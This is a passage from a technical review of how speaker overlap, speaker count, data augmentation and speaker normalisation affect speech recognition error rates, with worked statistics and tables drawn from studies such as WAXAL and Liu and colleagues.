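Here E measures improvement, so a negative G means the model did worse than its reference. All models trained on 30 hours of audio, so differences in quantity did not affect the comparison. Speech from a new collection caused larger losses than new noises or new rooms. When Conv-TasNet trained on speech from only one collection, its improvement in intelligibility was 68% below the reference. A new collection has different sentences and microphones as well as different speakers, so this figure does not reflect the effect of new voices alone.

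The speech recognition results in *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) show how misleading the raw difference can be. WAXAL is a collection of speech in African languages, most of it recorded where the speakers live or work. For the recognition part, people described pictures in their own words. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned MMS, a multilingual CTC recogniser from Meta, on WAXAL and tested it on FLEURS, in which people read Wikipedia sentences aloud. A version of MMS trained on FLEURS serves as the matched reference.

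| Trained on → tested on | Luganda | Lingala |
|---|---|---|
| WAXAL → WAXAL | 19% | 33% |
| WAXAL → FLEURS | 46% | 17% |
| FLEURS → FLEURS (matched reference) | 39% | 15% |
| Raw difference | +27 points | −16 points |
| Due to difficulty | +20 points | −18 points |
| Due to unfamiliarity | +7 points | +2 points |

In Luganda, most of the apparent failure on new data comes from FLEURS being harder. In Lingala, the recogniser did slightly worse than the reference on the unfamiliar collection, but comparing the two collections alone would miss this because it made half as many errors on the unfamiliar one as on the familiar one. The true effect of unfamiliarity may be larger, because Meta had already trained the released MMS model on FLEURS.

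A matched reference model can also have a higher error rate than the model it is compared with. When Diack and colleagues tested on Lingala speech from WAXAL, the model trained on FLEURS had a WER of 29%, and the one trained on WAXAL had 33%. This reversal may be chance, because repeated training runs of the WAXAL model gave an interval of about 4 points either side of its average. A reference shows what one particular model can do with familiar data, so it is a poor guide to difficulty if that model's training went badly.

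### Speaker overlap in 13 African languages

WAXAL also provides one of the largest direct comparisons of random and speaker-disjoint splits. In its first version, 13 of the 19 speech recognition languages had random splits. Diack and colleagues then split these 13 again so that no speaker appeared in both training and testing, with roughly 80% of the data for training. They fine-tuned three recognisers on each language: Google's Gemma 3n (a small language model with an audio encoder), OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, and MMS.

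| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random split | Fine-tuned, speaker-disjoint split | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 94.4% | 41.5% | 44.7% | 3.2 points | 7.6% |
| Whisper | 113.9% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 2.0 points | 4.3% |
| MMS | 51.5% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 2.1 points | 5.3% |

Diack and colleagues write that more than 94% of the improvement from fine-tuning survives when the overlap is gone. The share that survives is

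[E(before) − E(disjoint)] / [E(before) − E(random)]

The ratio is 94% for Gemma 3n (49.7 / 52.9) and 97% for Whisper, but only 82% for MMS (9.5 / 11.6), so the claim does not hold for all three recognisers.

The MMS figure compares scores from different sets of languages. MMS had no ready-made version for two of the 13 languages, Dagbani and Ikposo, so only the scores after fine-tuning include them. Both had above-average error rates after fine-tuning, and Ikposo's was 75.7%, so including them makes the improvement look smaller. Across the other 11 languages, the published results give an improvement of about 12 points with speaker-disjoint splits. If speaker overlap added the same 2.1 points in those languages, about 85% of the improvement remained without it.

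The share of the improvement that survives also depends heavily on the recogniser's initial error rate. Whisper and MMS lost almost the same number of points, but Whisper's WER started above 100%, which left much more room for improvement. The gap of 2 to 3 points is therefore more informative about unseen speakers than the 94% share.

Even that gap is uncertain, because the two splits have different test recordings. The speaker-disjoint test set might be slightly harder or easier for reasons unrelated to speaker familiarity. Comparing the recognisers' scores on both test sets before fine-tuning would have given a rough check, but Diack and colleagues report those scores only for the new one. Whisper's average also includes Malagasy, for which the fine-tuned model usually got stuck repeating itself. Its WER on Malagasy was 105.6%, plus or minus 21 points across training runs. That uncertainty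 alone could move the 13-language average by 1.6 points, almost as much as the whole gap.

The gaps for the other two recognisers are similar in size, which makes it more believable that the effect is modest. Each of the 13 languages had between 165 and 240 speakers, so even a recogniser trained on none of the test speakers was trained on well over a hundred others. The gap could be much larger in a collection with ten speakers.

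### Holding out one speaker at a time

Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2023), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, studied much smaller collections of about 1.5 to 19 hours of speech. For Fongbe, Wolof and Iban, they left out one speaker at a time. They left out one recording session at a time for Swahili, because the recordings did not identify the speakers, and for Hupa, because all the recordings came from one elder. They then made an equal number of random splits, with about 80% of the audio for training.

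| | Speakers or sessions | Average WER, one left out | Range | Average WER, random splits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | 27 speakers | 32.6% | 54.7 points | 32.0% | 4.9 points |
| Wolof | 18 speakers | 28.9% | 19.7 points | 28.4% | 1.2 points |
| Iban | 23 speakers | 16.9% | 12.7 points | 14.4% | 2.2 points |
| Swahili | 36 sessions | 26.3% | 17.6 points | 25.8% | 2.1 points |
| Hupa, carefully checked transcripts | 17 sessions | 55.7% | 31.8 points | 55.3% | 5.4 points |
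| Hupa, rougher transcripts | 34 sessions | 51.7% | 25.3 points | 52.9% | 4.6 points |

When one speaker was held out for testing, the word error rate (WER) could vary by 12.7 to 54.7 points depending on the speaker. A Fongbe recogniser tested on a single person could therefore seem excellent or nearly useless. But the average over all held-out speakers was close to the average over random splits. Liu and colleagues conclude that for very small collections, one random split can give an adequate estimate of the WER on new data.

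The first finding is convincing, and it applies to any test with very few speakers. The second is weaker evidence that unfamiliar voices raise the error rate only slightly. In Iban, the average error rate was 2.6 points higher for held-out speakers than for random splits, or 18% in relative terms. Some of that gap may come from how the averages are weighted. The held-out average counts all speakers equally, whereas a random split counts them in proportion to how much they recorded, and in Iban the amount of speech per person was related to the error rate.

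Two features of the experiment may also have hidden part of the gap. When Liu and colleagues held out one of 27 Fongbe speakers, the model still trained on the other 26, or about 96% of the speakers, but in the random splits it trained on only 80% of the audio. The random-split models trained on speech from the test speakers, which lowers the error rate, but they trained on less speech overall, which raises it. The recogniser for Fongbe, Wolof and Iban also transformed its input features separately for each speaker, an older form of speaker adaptation that already compensated for some of the differences between voices that the comparison was meant to reveal.

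Random splits gave such stable results because each new split changed the test sentences but kept mostly the same speakers. This stability helps when comparing two versions of a recogniser, but it does not show how much the results would change with 18 other Wolof speakers. Leave-one-speaker-out testing gives nearly the same average and also shows how widely accuracy varies between speakers, which matters to those for whom recognition is least accurate.

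One woman produced every Hupa recording, but the WER still varied by 25 to 32 points from session to session. Topic, recording quality and the length of her utterances could all have contributed. When speakers each record in one session, some of the difference between their results is probably due to the session.

### How many speakers a test needs

The range in these results can be turned into a rule about test size. Suppose a test has S speakers with n utterances each. Each speaker has their own long-run error rate, and these rates have a standard deviation of σ_b around the average for all speakers. Individual utterances have a standard deviation of σ_w around the rate of the person speaking. If the speakers are a random sample of users, the variance of the test score is

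Var = σ_b² / S + σ_w² / (S × n)

and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the test score and the true average. More utterances per person shrink only the second term. More people shrink both.

Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points between speakers, about what Liu and colleagues found in Wolof, and 20 points between one person's utterances. With 10 speakers and 100 utterances each, the variance of the mean is 36/10 + 400/1,000 = 4.0, so the standard error is 2.0 points.

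| Speakers | Utterances per speaker | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 200 | 1.95 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1.41 points |

Doubling the utterances takes as much recording and transcription as doubling the speakers, but hardly improves the estimate. Even with unlimited speech from the same 10 people, the standard error would stay at 1.9 points.

The gap is the difference between two scores, so it is less certain than either one. If the seen and unseen speakers are two separate groups of 10, each score has a variance of 4.0 and the gap has a standard error of √8, or about 2.8 points. If the measured gap is 5 points, the true gap could easily be 1 or 9. Researchers can measure the gap much more precisely by testing the same people on two models, only one of which was trained on other recordings of them. A person who mumbles is then difficult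 for both models, so most of the difference between individuals cancels out.

On these assumptions, testing on a tenth of the speakers in a WAXAL language, about 20 people, gives a standard error of roughly 1.4 points for that language and 0.4 points for the average of 13 languages. The choice of test speakers is therefore unlikely to explain an average gap of 2 or 3 points, though it could easily produce a gap of that size in a single language.

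Researchers often estimate the uncertainty in a word error rate (WER) with the bootstrap. They draw utterances from the test set at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size, and compute its WER. They repeat the whole process perhaps a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The usual version treats every utterance as independent. But if a recogniser has trouble with one sentence from a person, it will probably have trouble with the next, so a thousand utterances from ten people contain less information than a thousand utterances from a thousand people.

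Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, proposed drawing whole blocks, such as all the utterances of one speaker, instead of single utterances. They tested both methods on simulated errors, where the true difference between two recognisers was known. With blocks of 30 utterances and a correlation of 0.2 within each block, the usual 95% intervals contained the true difference only 54.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the block intervals. On real recordings, the block intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones for conversations and twice as wide for meetings. Diack and colleagues used the usual method to show that fine-tuning on WAXAL helps. The choice of method makes little difference when the WER falls by 50 points, but it would matter a great deal for a gap of 2 points.

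Resampling whole speakers does not make a confidence interval reliable when there are very few speakers. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) compares two ways of transcribing oral-history interviews with eight people. For one recogniser, resampling by interviewee gave a narrower interval than resampling by individual recording, the opposite of what one would expect. The paper warns against treating the narrower interval as stronger evidence, because with only eight people its limits depend too much on which people were included.

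### Larger effects in emotion and depression detection

In other speech tasks, most of a system's apparent success can come from speaker overlap, meaning that the same people appear in the training and test data. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured this effect using recorded interviews with 189 people. They chose 38 people for testing and used half of their speech, 714 segments, as the test set. One model trained on 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. A second trained on 4,403 of those segments plus the remaining 714 from the test speakers. Both models had the same test set and amount of training data, so only the speaker overlap differed.

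A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to detect depression classified 97.65% of speech segments correctly when the test speakers were also in its training data, and 58.74% when they were not. About 70% of the participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" might well have been more accurate than the model was on unseen speakers.

Everyone in this dataset did one interview and has one label, so a model that recognises a voice from training can give the correct label from the voice alone. The same applies to accent identification. In *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026), a system scored 100% when the training and test files came from the same speakers, and 81.4% when they came from different speakers. In speech recognition, by contrast, the correct answer changes with every sentence, so recognising the speaker helps with pronunciation but does little to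 predict the next words, unless people repeat sentences or always talk about the same subject.

Emotion recognition falls in between, because the same actor performs anger, sadness and joy, but a model can learn how that actor sounds when angry. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) retested seven published model designs on small collections of acted speech. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when no speaker was in both the training and test sets. The largest drop, from 88.1% to 25.0% with chance at 14.3%, was on a collection of only four speakers. Leaving one of them out gives a model very little variety to learn from, which partly explains the drop. Some of the original studies had also made altered copies of recordings before splitting the data, which put near-duplicates of training recordings in the test set.

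Baah-Mensah and Owusu advise reading each gap alongside the score on seen speakers. One model's score fell by only 8 to 22 points on unseen speakers, but it never exceeded 62% when the test speakers were also in the training data, so it had less room to fall. A speech recogniser that makes many errors for everyone can likewise have a small gap and still be a poor choice for new users.

### When the training data is secret

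Outsiders cannot check who is in a company's undisclosed training data. A speaker-disjoint split does not solve this problem, because it controls only the data used for fine-tuning. In the WAXAL experiment, for instance, the test speakers were absent from the WAXAL training recordings, but they may have been in the data used earlier to train Whisper or Gemma 3n.

*PazaBench* (2026), a comparison of recognisers for African languages, accepts this limit and recommends using its scores to compare recognisers under the same conditions, not as absolute estimates of how well each one handles new speech. Even a ranking can be unfair if only one of the recognisers was trained on the test recordings. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) points to a published model whose documentation lists a Swiss German test set among its training and evaluation data.

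Srivastav and colleagues use several test sets for each part of their leaderboard, so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out. They also include data whose licence forbids commercial use, which gives companies a legal reason not to train on it. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced private test sets for the same leaderboard. Developers cannot train on these recordings, but they may have other recordings of the same speakers.

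Lebryk and colleagues found indirect evidence that familiarity with a public test can affect a recogniser's output. They looked for errors in the official transcripts of VoxPopuli recordings, such as a missing "thank you" that the speaker clearly says. Several of the highest-scoring open models reproduced these errors, which lowers their WER on the test but makes their transcripts less accurate. The models often did the same with synthetic speech in the test speakers' voices, but less often with generic voices or newly collected speakers. A recogniser may therefore score better on these test speakers than it would for a new user.

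Researchers can avoid testing a model on recordings it was trained on by using recordings made after its training ended. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) did this with newly uploaded videos. But the speaker in a new recording may still be in the training data, since someone who posts a video today may have posted hundreds before. For their audiobook test, Lebryk and colleagues therefore chose 14 volunteers whose first listed recordings appeared after every model's training had ended.

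## More speakers or more hours in the training data

With money for a thousand hours of recordings, a developer could record ten people for 100 hours each or a thousand people for one hour each. Both plans can cover the same sentences, but recording a thousand people captures a hundred times as many voices. Suppose one person in a hundred sounds enough like a new user for the recogniser to benefit from their recordings. The chance that K training speakers include at least one such person is

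P = 1 − 0.99ᴷ

This is about 10% for ten speakers, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.9% for a thousand, however long each one talks. Jin and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why practising with several speakers helps human listeners. The formula doesn't account for a recogniser's ability to combine what it learns from several partly similar voices, but it shows why extra speakers help a lot at first and hardly at all later.

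### The same hours from more people

*Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off on accents absent from the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a 300-million-weight version of Meta's multilingual MMS model. Within each language, all the training speakers had the same accent. The English speakers were American audiobook readers, the Spanish speakers were Mexican, and the Mandarin speakers came from Anhui province. The test speakers were non-native English speakers with six first languages, people from four regions of Spain, and people from seven other parts of China.

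The researchers kept the total amount of speech fixed, so each speaker contributed less as the number of speakers rose. The table gives the CER on the unseen accents, averaged over three training runs.

| | Total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

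Tripling the number of speakers cut errors by a relative 9% in English, 8% in Spanish and 34% in Mandarin. The Mandarin figure probably overstates the benefit, because those models were trained on so little speech that they barely worked. When Yong and colleagues used five hours of Mandarin, adding speakers lowered the character error rate only from 23.1% to 21.3%. Even the model with the 23.1% error rate was far more accurate than the best one trained on half as much speech, so adding hours matters a great deal when there are very few.

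Yong and colleagues also trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from a single person. As the hours increased, the CER fell steadily on American speakers, whose accent was familiar, but stayed at about 20% on non-native speakers, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar accents widened. A model trained on five hours in total from 15 people had a CER of 15.7% on the non-native speakers.

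With five or more training speakers, longer recordings from each reduced errors on unseen accents, though sometimes by less than adding speakers would have. In Mandarin, training on ten people for 10 minutes each worked better than training on five for 30 minutes each. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) describes a similar result for Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man. The best recogniser learned from 102 minutes of speech by more than ten people, while a single-speaker system became less accurate when its training data grew.

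A 1990 experiment suggests that a few speakers can sometimes be enough. Kubala and Schwartz built a speaker-independent system from the recordings of 12 people, each of whom had provided a large amount of speech. They trained a separate model on each person and then averaged the models' statistics. The WER was 7.5%, comparable to their best result with 109 speakers. The task was Resource Management, which has a small vocabulary, and that may be why 12 speakers were enough.

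### Adding accents without adding speakers

In another experiment, Yong and colleagues kept the number of speakers and the hours constant and changed only the mix of accents. They began with 20 Americans who contributed an hour each, then replaced up to four of them with one speaker each from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. As more speakers were replaced, the CER on non-native English fell and then rose. Spanish showed the same pattern, and in Mandarin the replacements brought no benefit. Yong and colleagues conclude that a recogniser does not need a wider range of accents in training to cope with new ones.

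The experiment was a weak test of the effect of accents. At most four of the 20 English speakers had a different accent, with only one speaker per accent, so an effect of the Irish accent could equally be an effect of that particular speaker. All four accents were native, whereas the test speakers' first languages included Korean, Arabic and Vietnamese. If training recordings help to the extent that they resemble the new speaker, adding another Canadian would do little to improve recognition of a Korean speaker's English. The base model's earlier training on many languages may also have covered some of the sounds that non-native speakers carry over into English.

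Yong and colleagues chose the uneven mix to imitate real datasets, citing a large English collection in which nearly 95% of the recordings have an American or English accent. Their result is good evidence that adding a handful of speakers with other accents makes little difference in such a collection. It is much weaker evidence about a training set that has equal numbers of speakers with each accent, or one that includes the accents of future users.

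### Speech without transcripts

Developers often have far more audio than they can afford to transcribe, and they can use the untranscribed audio in two main ways. In self-training, a recogniser first learns from the transcribed recordings. It then transcribes the remaining audio and trains on its own output as if it were correct, replacing its earlier transcripts as it improves. Self-supervised pre-training, as in wav2vec 2.0, needs transcripts only for fine-tuning.

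*More Speaking or More Speakers?* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, varying the number of speakers and the hours of speech separately. None of the test speakers appeared in training. The WERs below are for models with about 10 hours of transcribed speech, tested on the harder of LibriSpeech's two development sets.

| Untranscribed speech | Method | 24 transcribed speakers | 120 transcribed speakers | 251 transcribed speakers |
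|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 hours, 260 speakers | Self-training | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| 108 hours, 260 speakers | wav2vec 2.0 Large | 52.6% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| 860 hours, 2,087 speakers | Self-training | 18.8% | 15.6% | 16.3% |
| 860 hours, 2,087 speakers | wav2vec 2.0 Large | 16.3% | 14.9% | 14.5% |

With 108 hours of untranscribed speech, the self-trained recogniser improved by 5.1 points when the number of transcribed speakers rose from 24 to 120. More than doubling the number from there made almost no difference. Self-training probably needs a variety of transcribed voices because the early recogniser transcribes all the other audio. A recogniser trained on only 24 people makes more mistakes on other voices and then trains on those mistakes.

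The wav2vec model's accuracy depended far more on the hours of untranscribed speech than on the number of speakers in it. With 120 transcribed speakers, increasing the pre-training data about eightfold, from 108 to 860 hours from the same 2,087 people, lowered the WER from 46.8% to 14.9%. A similar increase in the number of untranscribed speakers, from 260 to 2,087 with the total fixed at 108 hours, lowered the WER only from 49.7% to 46.8%.

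Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The figure for the smaller wav2vec model, for example, rose from 43.4% to 47.7% when the number of untranscribed speakers doubled from 520 to 1,040, then fell to 39.8% at 2,087. Berrebbi and colleagues also started with 260 untranscribed speakers, which may already have been enough to get most of the benefit.

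Diversity seems to matter little in much larger collections too. *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of selecting half of a 25,000-hour collection of English. When recordings were grouped by voice and sampled evenly from the groups, the final recogniser had a WER of 17.97%, compared with 18.54% for a random half. In a collection a tenth the size, the difference was only 0.1 points. Choosing the longest recordings worked better in both collections. A random half of 25,000 hours probably includes so many voices that selecting for more gains little.

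Extra hours also stop helping eventually, at a point that depends on the method. *GigaAM* (2025) describes a model that learns to imitate features of an existing recogniser. The model's accuracy hardly changed beyond 6,000 hours of untranscribed audio.

### Changing the speed and pitch of recordings

When developers cannot recruit more people, they can alter the recordings they have. The simplest method, speed perturbation, plays each recording slightly faster or slower. This changes the frequencies as well as the tempo, as *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias* (2023) explains. If the original waveform is s(t) and its spectrum is S(ω), playing it at β times the normal speed gives

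s(βt), with the spectrum S(ω/β) / β

Playing a recording at 1.1 times normal speed raises every frequency by 10%. For a speaker with a 17.5 cm vocal tract, the formants of the neutral vowel move from 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz to 550, 1,650 and 2,750 Hz, the same as those of a 15.9 cm tract. The altered recording therefore resembles a faster talker with a higher voice and a shorter tract. At 0.9 times normal speed, it resembles a slower talker with a lower voice and a 19.4 cm tract. Speed perturbation does not change the accent or the choice of words.

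Part of the benefit may come from the change in tempo alone. *Data Techniques For Online End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2020) stretched the spectrogram only along the time axis, which left the formant frequencies unchanged. Using speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 still lowered the phoneme error rate from 23.71% to 21.67%.

*An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR* (Ogun, Colotte and Vincent, 2025) compared several kinds of alteration in one setting. A recogniser trained on 50 hours of Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, had a WER of 46.3%. Randomly changing the tempo by up to 10% during training, again without moving the frequencies, lowered the WER to 44.8%, while randomly shifting the pitch by up to two semitones raised it to 48.2%.

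Pitch shifts had the opposite effect in *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026), a study of non-native speech. Leaving them out of a set of five alterations raised the phoneme error rate from 13.49% to 13.94%. The paper suggests that they help because learners' pitch varies so much. But leaving out any one of the five raised the rate by 0.27 to 0.45 points, so pitch shifts were only slightly more useful than the others.

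### Converted voices

Voice conversion changes a recording so that someone else seems to be saying the same words. This adds new voices without new sentences, and Ogun and colleagues found that it barely improved their recogniser. Adding 100 hours of speech converted into 2,457 new voices to the 50 hours of real speech lowered the WER from 46.3% to 46.0%. Using nearly 20,000 voices brought no further improvement.

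Voice conversion was more useful when the original speech had very few voices. In *Enhancing Speech Recognition through Text-to-Speech and Voice Conversion Augmentation*, Ozkose and Haznedaroglu (2026) trained a recogniser for Turkish calls to a bank on 20 hours of speech from two synthetic voices. Its WER on real calls was 97.1%. Converting the same speech into the voices of 1,281 people lowered the WER to 75.5%, still more than twice the 34.4% achieved by training on 20 hours of real calls. Some of the improvement may come from sound quality, because the converted speech was less uniformly clean and therefore more like a telephone call.

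Ozkose and Haznedaroglu also added synthetic and converted speech to real calls. With 10 hours of real calls, the best combination lowered the WER from 58.7% to 46.6%. With 50 hours, the WER fell only from 25.5% to 25.2% at best.

### Synthetic voices

A speech synthesiser can provide new sentences as well as new voices. When Ogun and colleagues added 100 hours of synthetic speech, in the voices of people already in their 50 hours of real data, the WER fell from 46.3% to 41.0%, about as much as when they added another 50 hours of real speech. Adding 2,457 new voices, with the hours unchanged, lowered the WER only to 40.2%, and adding more returned it to about 41%. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than new speakers, and new sentences were an important part of it.

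Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, varied the number of voices more finely. They cloned each child's voice from one short clip of the child telling a story, and fine-tuned a small Whisper model on 16,000 synthetic utterances. They tested it on different children, who were talking to a science tutor. With 5 voices the WER was 22.6%, no better than the original model's 22.2%. With 40 voices it was 20.8%, and with 80 it was 21.3%. Synthesizing each sentence in about eight voices also seemed to work better than giving each voice its own sentences.

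Training on synthetic speech lowered the WER for real children telling stories from 19.8% to 16.4%, while training on real recordings lowered it to 8.8%. Training on both gave 9.2%, so adding synthetic speech to the real recordings did not help.

Error rates can even be higher with more voices. In *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper on about 32 hours of synthetic Hindi. The average WER over eight test sets fell from 61.3% with one cloned voice to 54.6% with ten, but was between 64.5% and 66.7% with 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They suggest that Whisper had already been trained on many speakers before fine-tuning. That could explain why extra voices stopped helping, but not why the WER rose by about 10 to 12 points. Some of the cloned voices may have been poor, which could have contributed to the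 rise.

The number of real speakers also affects how useful synthetic ones are. *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models* (Lugosch, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) tested models that identify the meaning of spoken commands without transcribing them. Accuracy rose sharply up to about 15 synthetic voices and then levelled off. A model trained on three real speakers did better than one trained on all 22 synthetic voices. Adding the synthetic voices to real ones clearly helped until there were about 40 real speakers.

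Each extra hour of synthetic speech also tends to help less than the one before. *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) studies speakers who switch between languages. Going from 100 to 200 synthetic hours cut errors by 23%, but going from 400 to 500 cut them by only 2.5%. With 300 total hours of training data, real plus synthetic speech gave an error rate of 12.6% on one test set, compared with 13.4% for real speech plus speed perturbation.

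### Synthetic accents

Developers can also synthesise speech in an accent for which they have hardly any recordings. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) started with ten utterances, about 36 seconds, from one speaker of Indian English and the same from one speaker of Korean English. They adapted a synthesiser to each voice and used a large language model to edit the phonemes of American English sentences to suit the accent, for instance by starting "will" with a "v" for Indian English. They then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on 500 of these synthetic utterances and tested it on real speech from the imitated speaker and two others with the same accent.

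| Test speakers | Before fine-tuning | Synthetic speech | Real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English, imitated speaker | 25.4% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Indian English, average of two others | 25.7% | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| Korean English, imitated speaker | 28.1% | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| Korean English, average of two others | 21.0% | 13.6% | 12.0% |

The synthetic speech helped the other speakers at least about as much as the imitated one, so the recogniser had not merely learned one person's voice. It may not have learned much about the accent either. When Halychanskyi and colleagues replaced phonemes at random at the same rate instead, the benefit was nearly as large for Indian English and only modestly smaller for Korean English. For Indian English they also tried the phonemes real speakers had used, and the result was usually within a point of the random version. Most of the gain from changing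 phonemes seems to come from making the recogniser more tolerant of varied pronunciation.

Synthetic speech helped only when real accented speech was extremely scarce. With three real utterances of Indian English, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered the WER from 19.5% to 16.8%. With five real utterances of Korean English, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered it from 20.4% to 15.8%. Beyond about eight real utterances for Indian English and 25 for Korean English, the recogniser did better without the synthetic speech. Halychanskyi and colleagues always added all 500 synthetic utterances, and a smaller number might have continued to help as more real speech was added.

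## Making the recogniser less sensitive to who is speaking

Besides collecting speech from more people, developers can try to make the recogniser less sensitive to differences between voices. Some methods remove signs of the speaker from the features. Others give the recogniser extra information about the speaker so that it can adjust for that person's voice. None of these methods needs transcribed speech from the new speaker.

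### Correcting the spectrogram

The oldest methods adjust the spectrogram before the recogniser uses it. Mean and variance normalisation works on one frequency band at a time. The system computes the band's average μ and standard deviation σ over a recording, then replaces each value x with

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

If a microphone halves the energy in a frequency band, every value in that band of the log spectrogram shifts by log 0.5. The band's average shifts by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes the microphone's effect. This also removes steady properties of a voice, such as weak high frequencies. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, evens out how widely the values vary.

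If a recording contains only the word "stop", its average features reflect that word as much as the speaker, so subtracting them removes useful information. Normalisation also leaves each formant in its original frequency band, so it can't correct for the higher formants that a short vocal tract produces.

Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN), a method from the 1990s, does move the formants, by frequency warping. In the simplest version, it multiplies every frequency by one factor, a. In the earlier example of the neutral vowel, a 14 cm tract had formants at 625, 1,875 and 3,125 Hz. A factor of 14 / 17.5 = 0.8 gives

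0.8 × 625 = 500, 0.8 × 1,875 = 1,500, 0.8 × 3,125 = 2,500

These are the formants of a 17.5 cm tract. The system doesn't know the speaker's tract length, so it chooses the factor by likelihood. It first transcribes the unwarped recording to get a draft W. It then warps the recording by each of a set of candidate factors and keeps the one that makes the audio most probable given the draft:

a* = the value of a that maximises p(Xᵃ | W)

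Here Xᵃ is the recording warped by a. The system then transcribes this warped recording. If the draft transcript is badly wrong, the warping factor fits the wrong words. Even the best factor cannot undo differences in the shape of the tongue and lips, or an accent that uses different vowels.

Whisper does not use vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN). Radford and colleagues scaled its features the same way for all speakers and left the model to learn about differences between vocal tracts from its training data. Speed perturbation, which varies the apparent vocal tract length in the training data, is still common.

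### Describing the speaker to the recogniser

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a voice. One kind, the i-vector, uses perhaps a hundred numbers to summarise how the sounds in a recording differ from average speech. Another, the x-vector, comes from a neural network trained to identify speakers. The recogniser takes the embedding as input along with the spectrogram. This can help it distinguish one person's "ship" from another's "sheep" when the vowel is ambiguous.

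In *Enhancing and Adversarial*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022) added i-vectors to a 12-block Conformer trained on 300 hours of telephone calls by 520 people. The WER on test calls fell from 12.4% to 11.9%. All of the improvement came from CallHome, the harder half of the test, where the WER fell from 17.3% to 16.1%. On the other half, it rose from 7.6% to 7.7%.

A new speaker's embedding may be unlike any in the training data. With 520 training speakers, the recogniser learns to handle embeddings near those 520 voices. Its response to other embeddings is unreliable, and it may apply a correction that suits someone else. *Speaker-Invariant Training via Adversarial Learning* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that short recordings make this worse because they give a less accurate i-vector. It adds that a system which needs the whole utterance to compute an i-vector cannot transcribe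 while the person is still talking.

In *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks*, Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues (2023) tested i-vectors on unfamiliar accents. They trained recognisers on Common Voice recordings of accents from Australia, Canada, England, Scotland and the United States, then tested them on other speakers with these accents and nine others. With 100 hours of training data, i-vectors made almost no difference. With about 620 hours, i-vectors raised the WER from 13.5% to 13.7% on unseen accents and from 6.0% to 6.4% on seen ones, so unfamiliar embeddings can't fully explain why i-vectors failed to help.

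Whisper and most other large recognisers take no speaker embedding, but a Transformer or Conformer can infer a good deal about the voice from the rest of the sentence. When Zhou and colleagues trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech without embeddings, a classifier could identify the speaker from the recogniser's lower blocks almost 100% of the time.

### Training against a speaker classifier

Adversarial training tries to remove the speaker from the features. During training, a second network, the speaker classifier, receives features from inside the recogniser and tries to name the speaker. The recogniser learns to transcribe the words while making the classifier fail. Its loss is

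L = L_words − λ × L_speaker

L_words is the transcription loss, and L_speaker is high when the classifier identifies the wrong speaker. Because L_speaker is subtracted, the recogniser's total loss falls as the classifier's errors increase, and λ sets the weight given to L_speaker.

The two networks pull in opposite directions, but a gradient reversal layer between them lets developers train both at once. It passes the features to the classifier unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the classifier's gradient by −λ. With θ for the weights below the layer, φ for the classifier's weights and μ now for the size of each training step, the updates are

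θ ← θ − μ (∂L_words/∂θ − λ ∂L_speaker/∂θ)

φ ← φ − μ ∂L_speaker/∂φ

During training, the classifier gets better at identifying speakers, while the layers below it learn to produce features that make speakers harder to identify. Developers discard the classifier after training, so it doesn't slow the finished recogniser.

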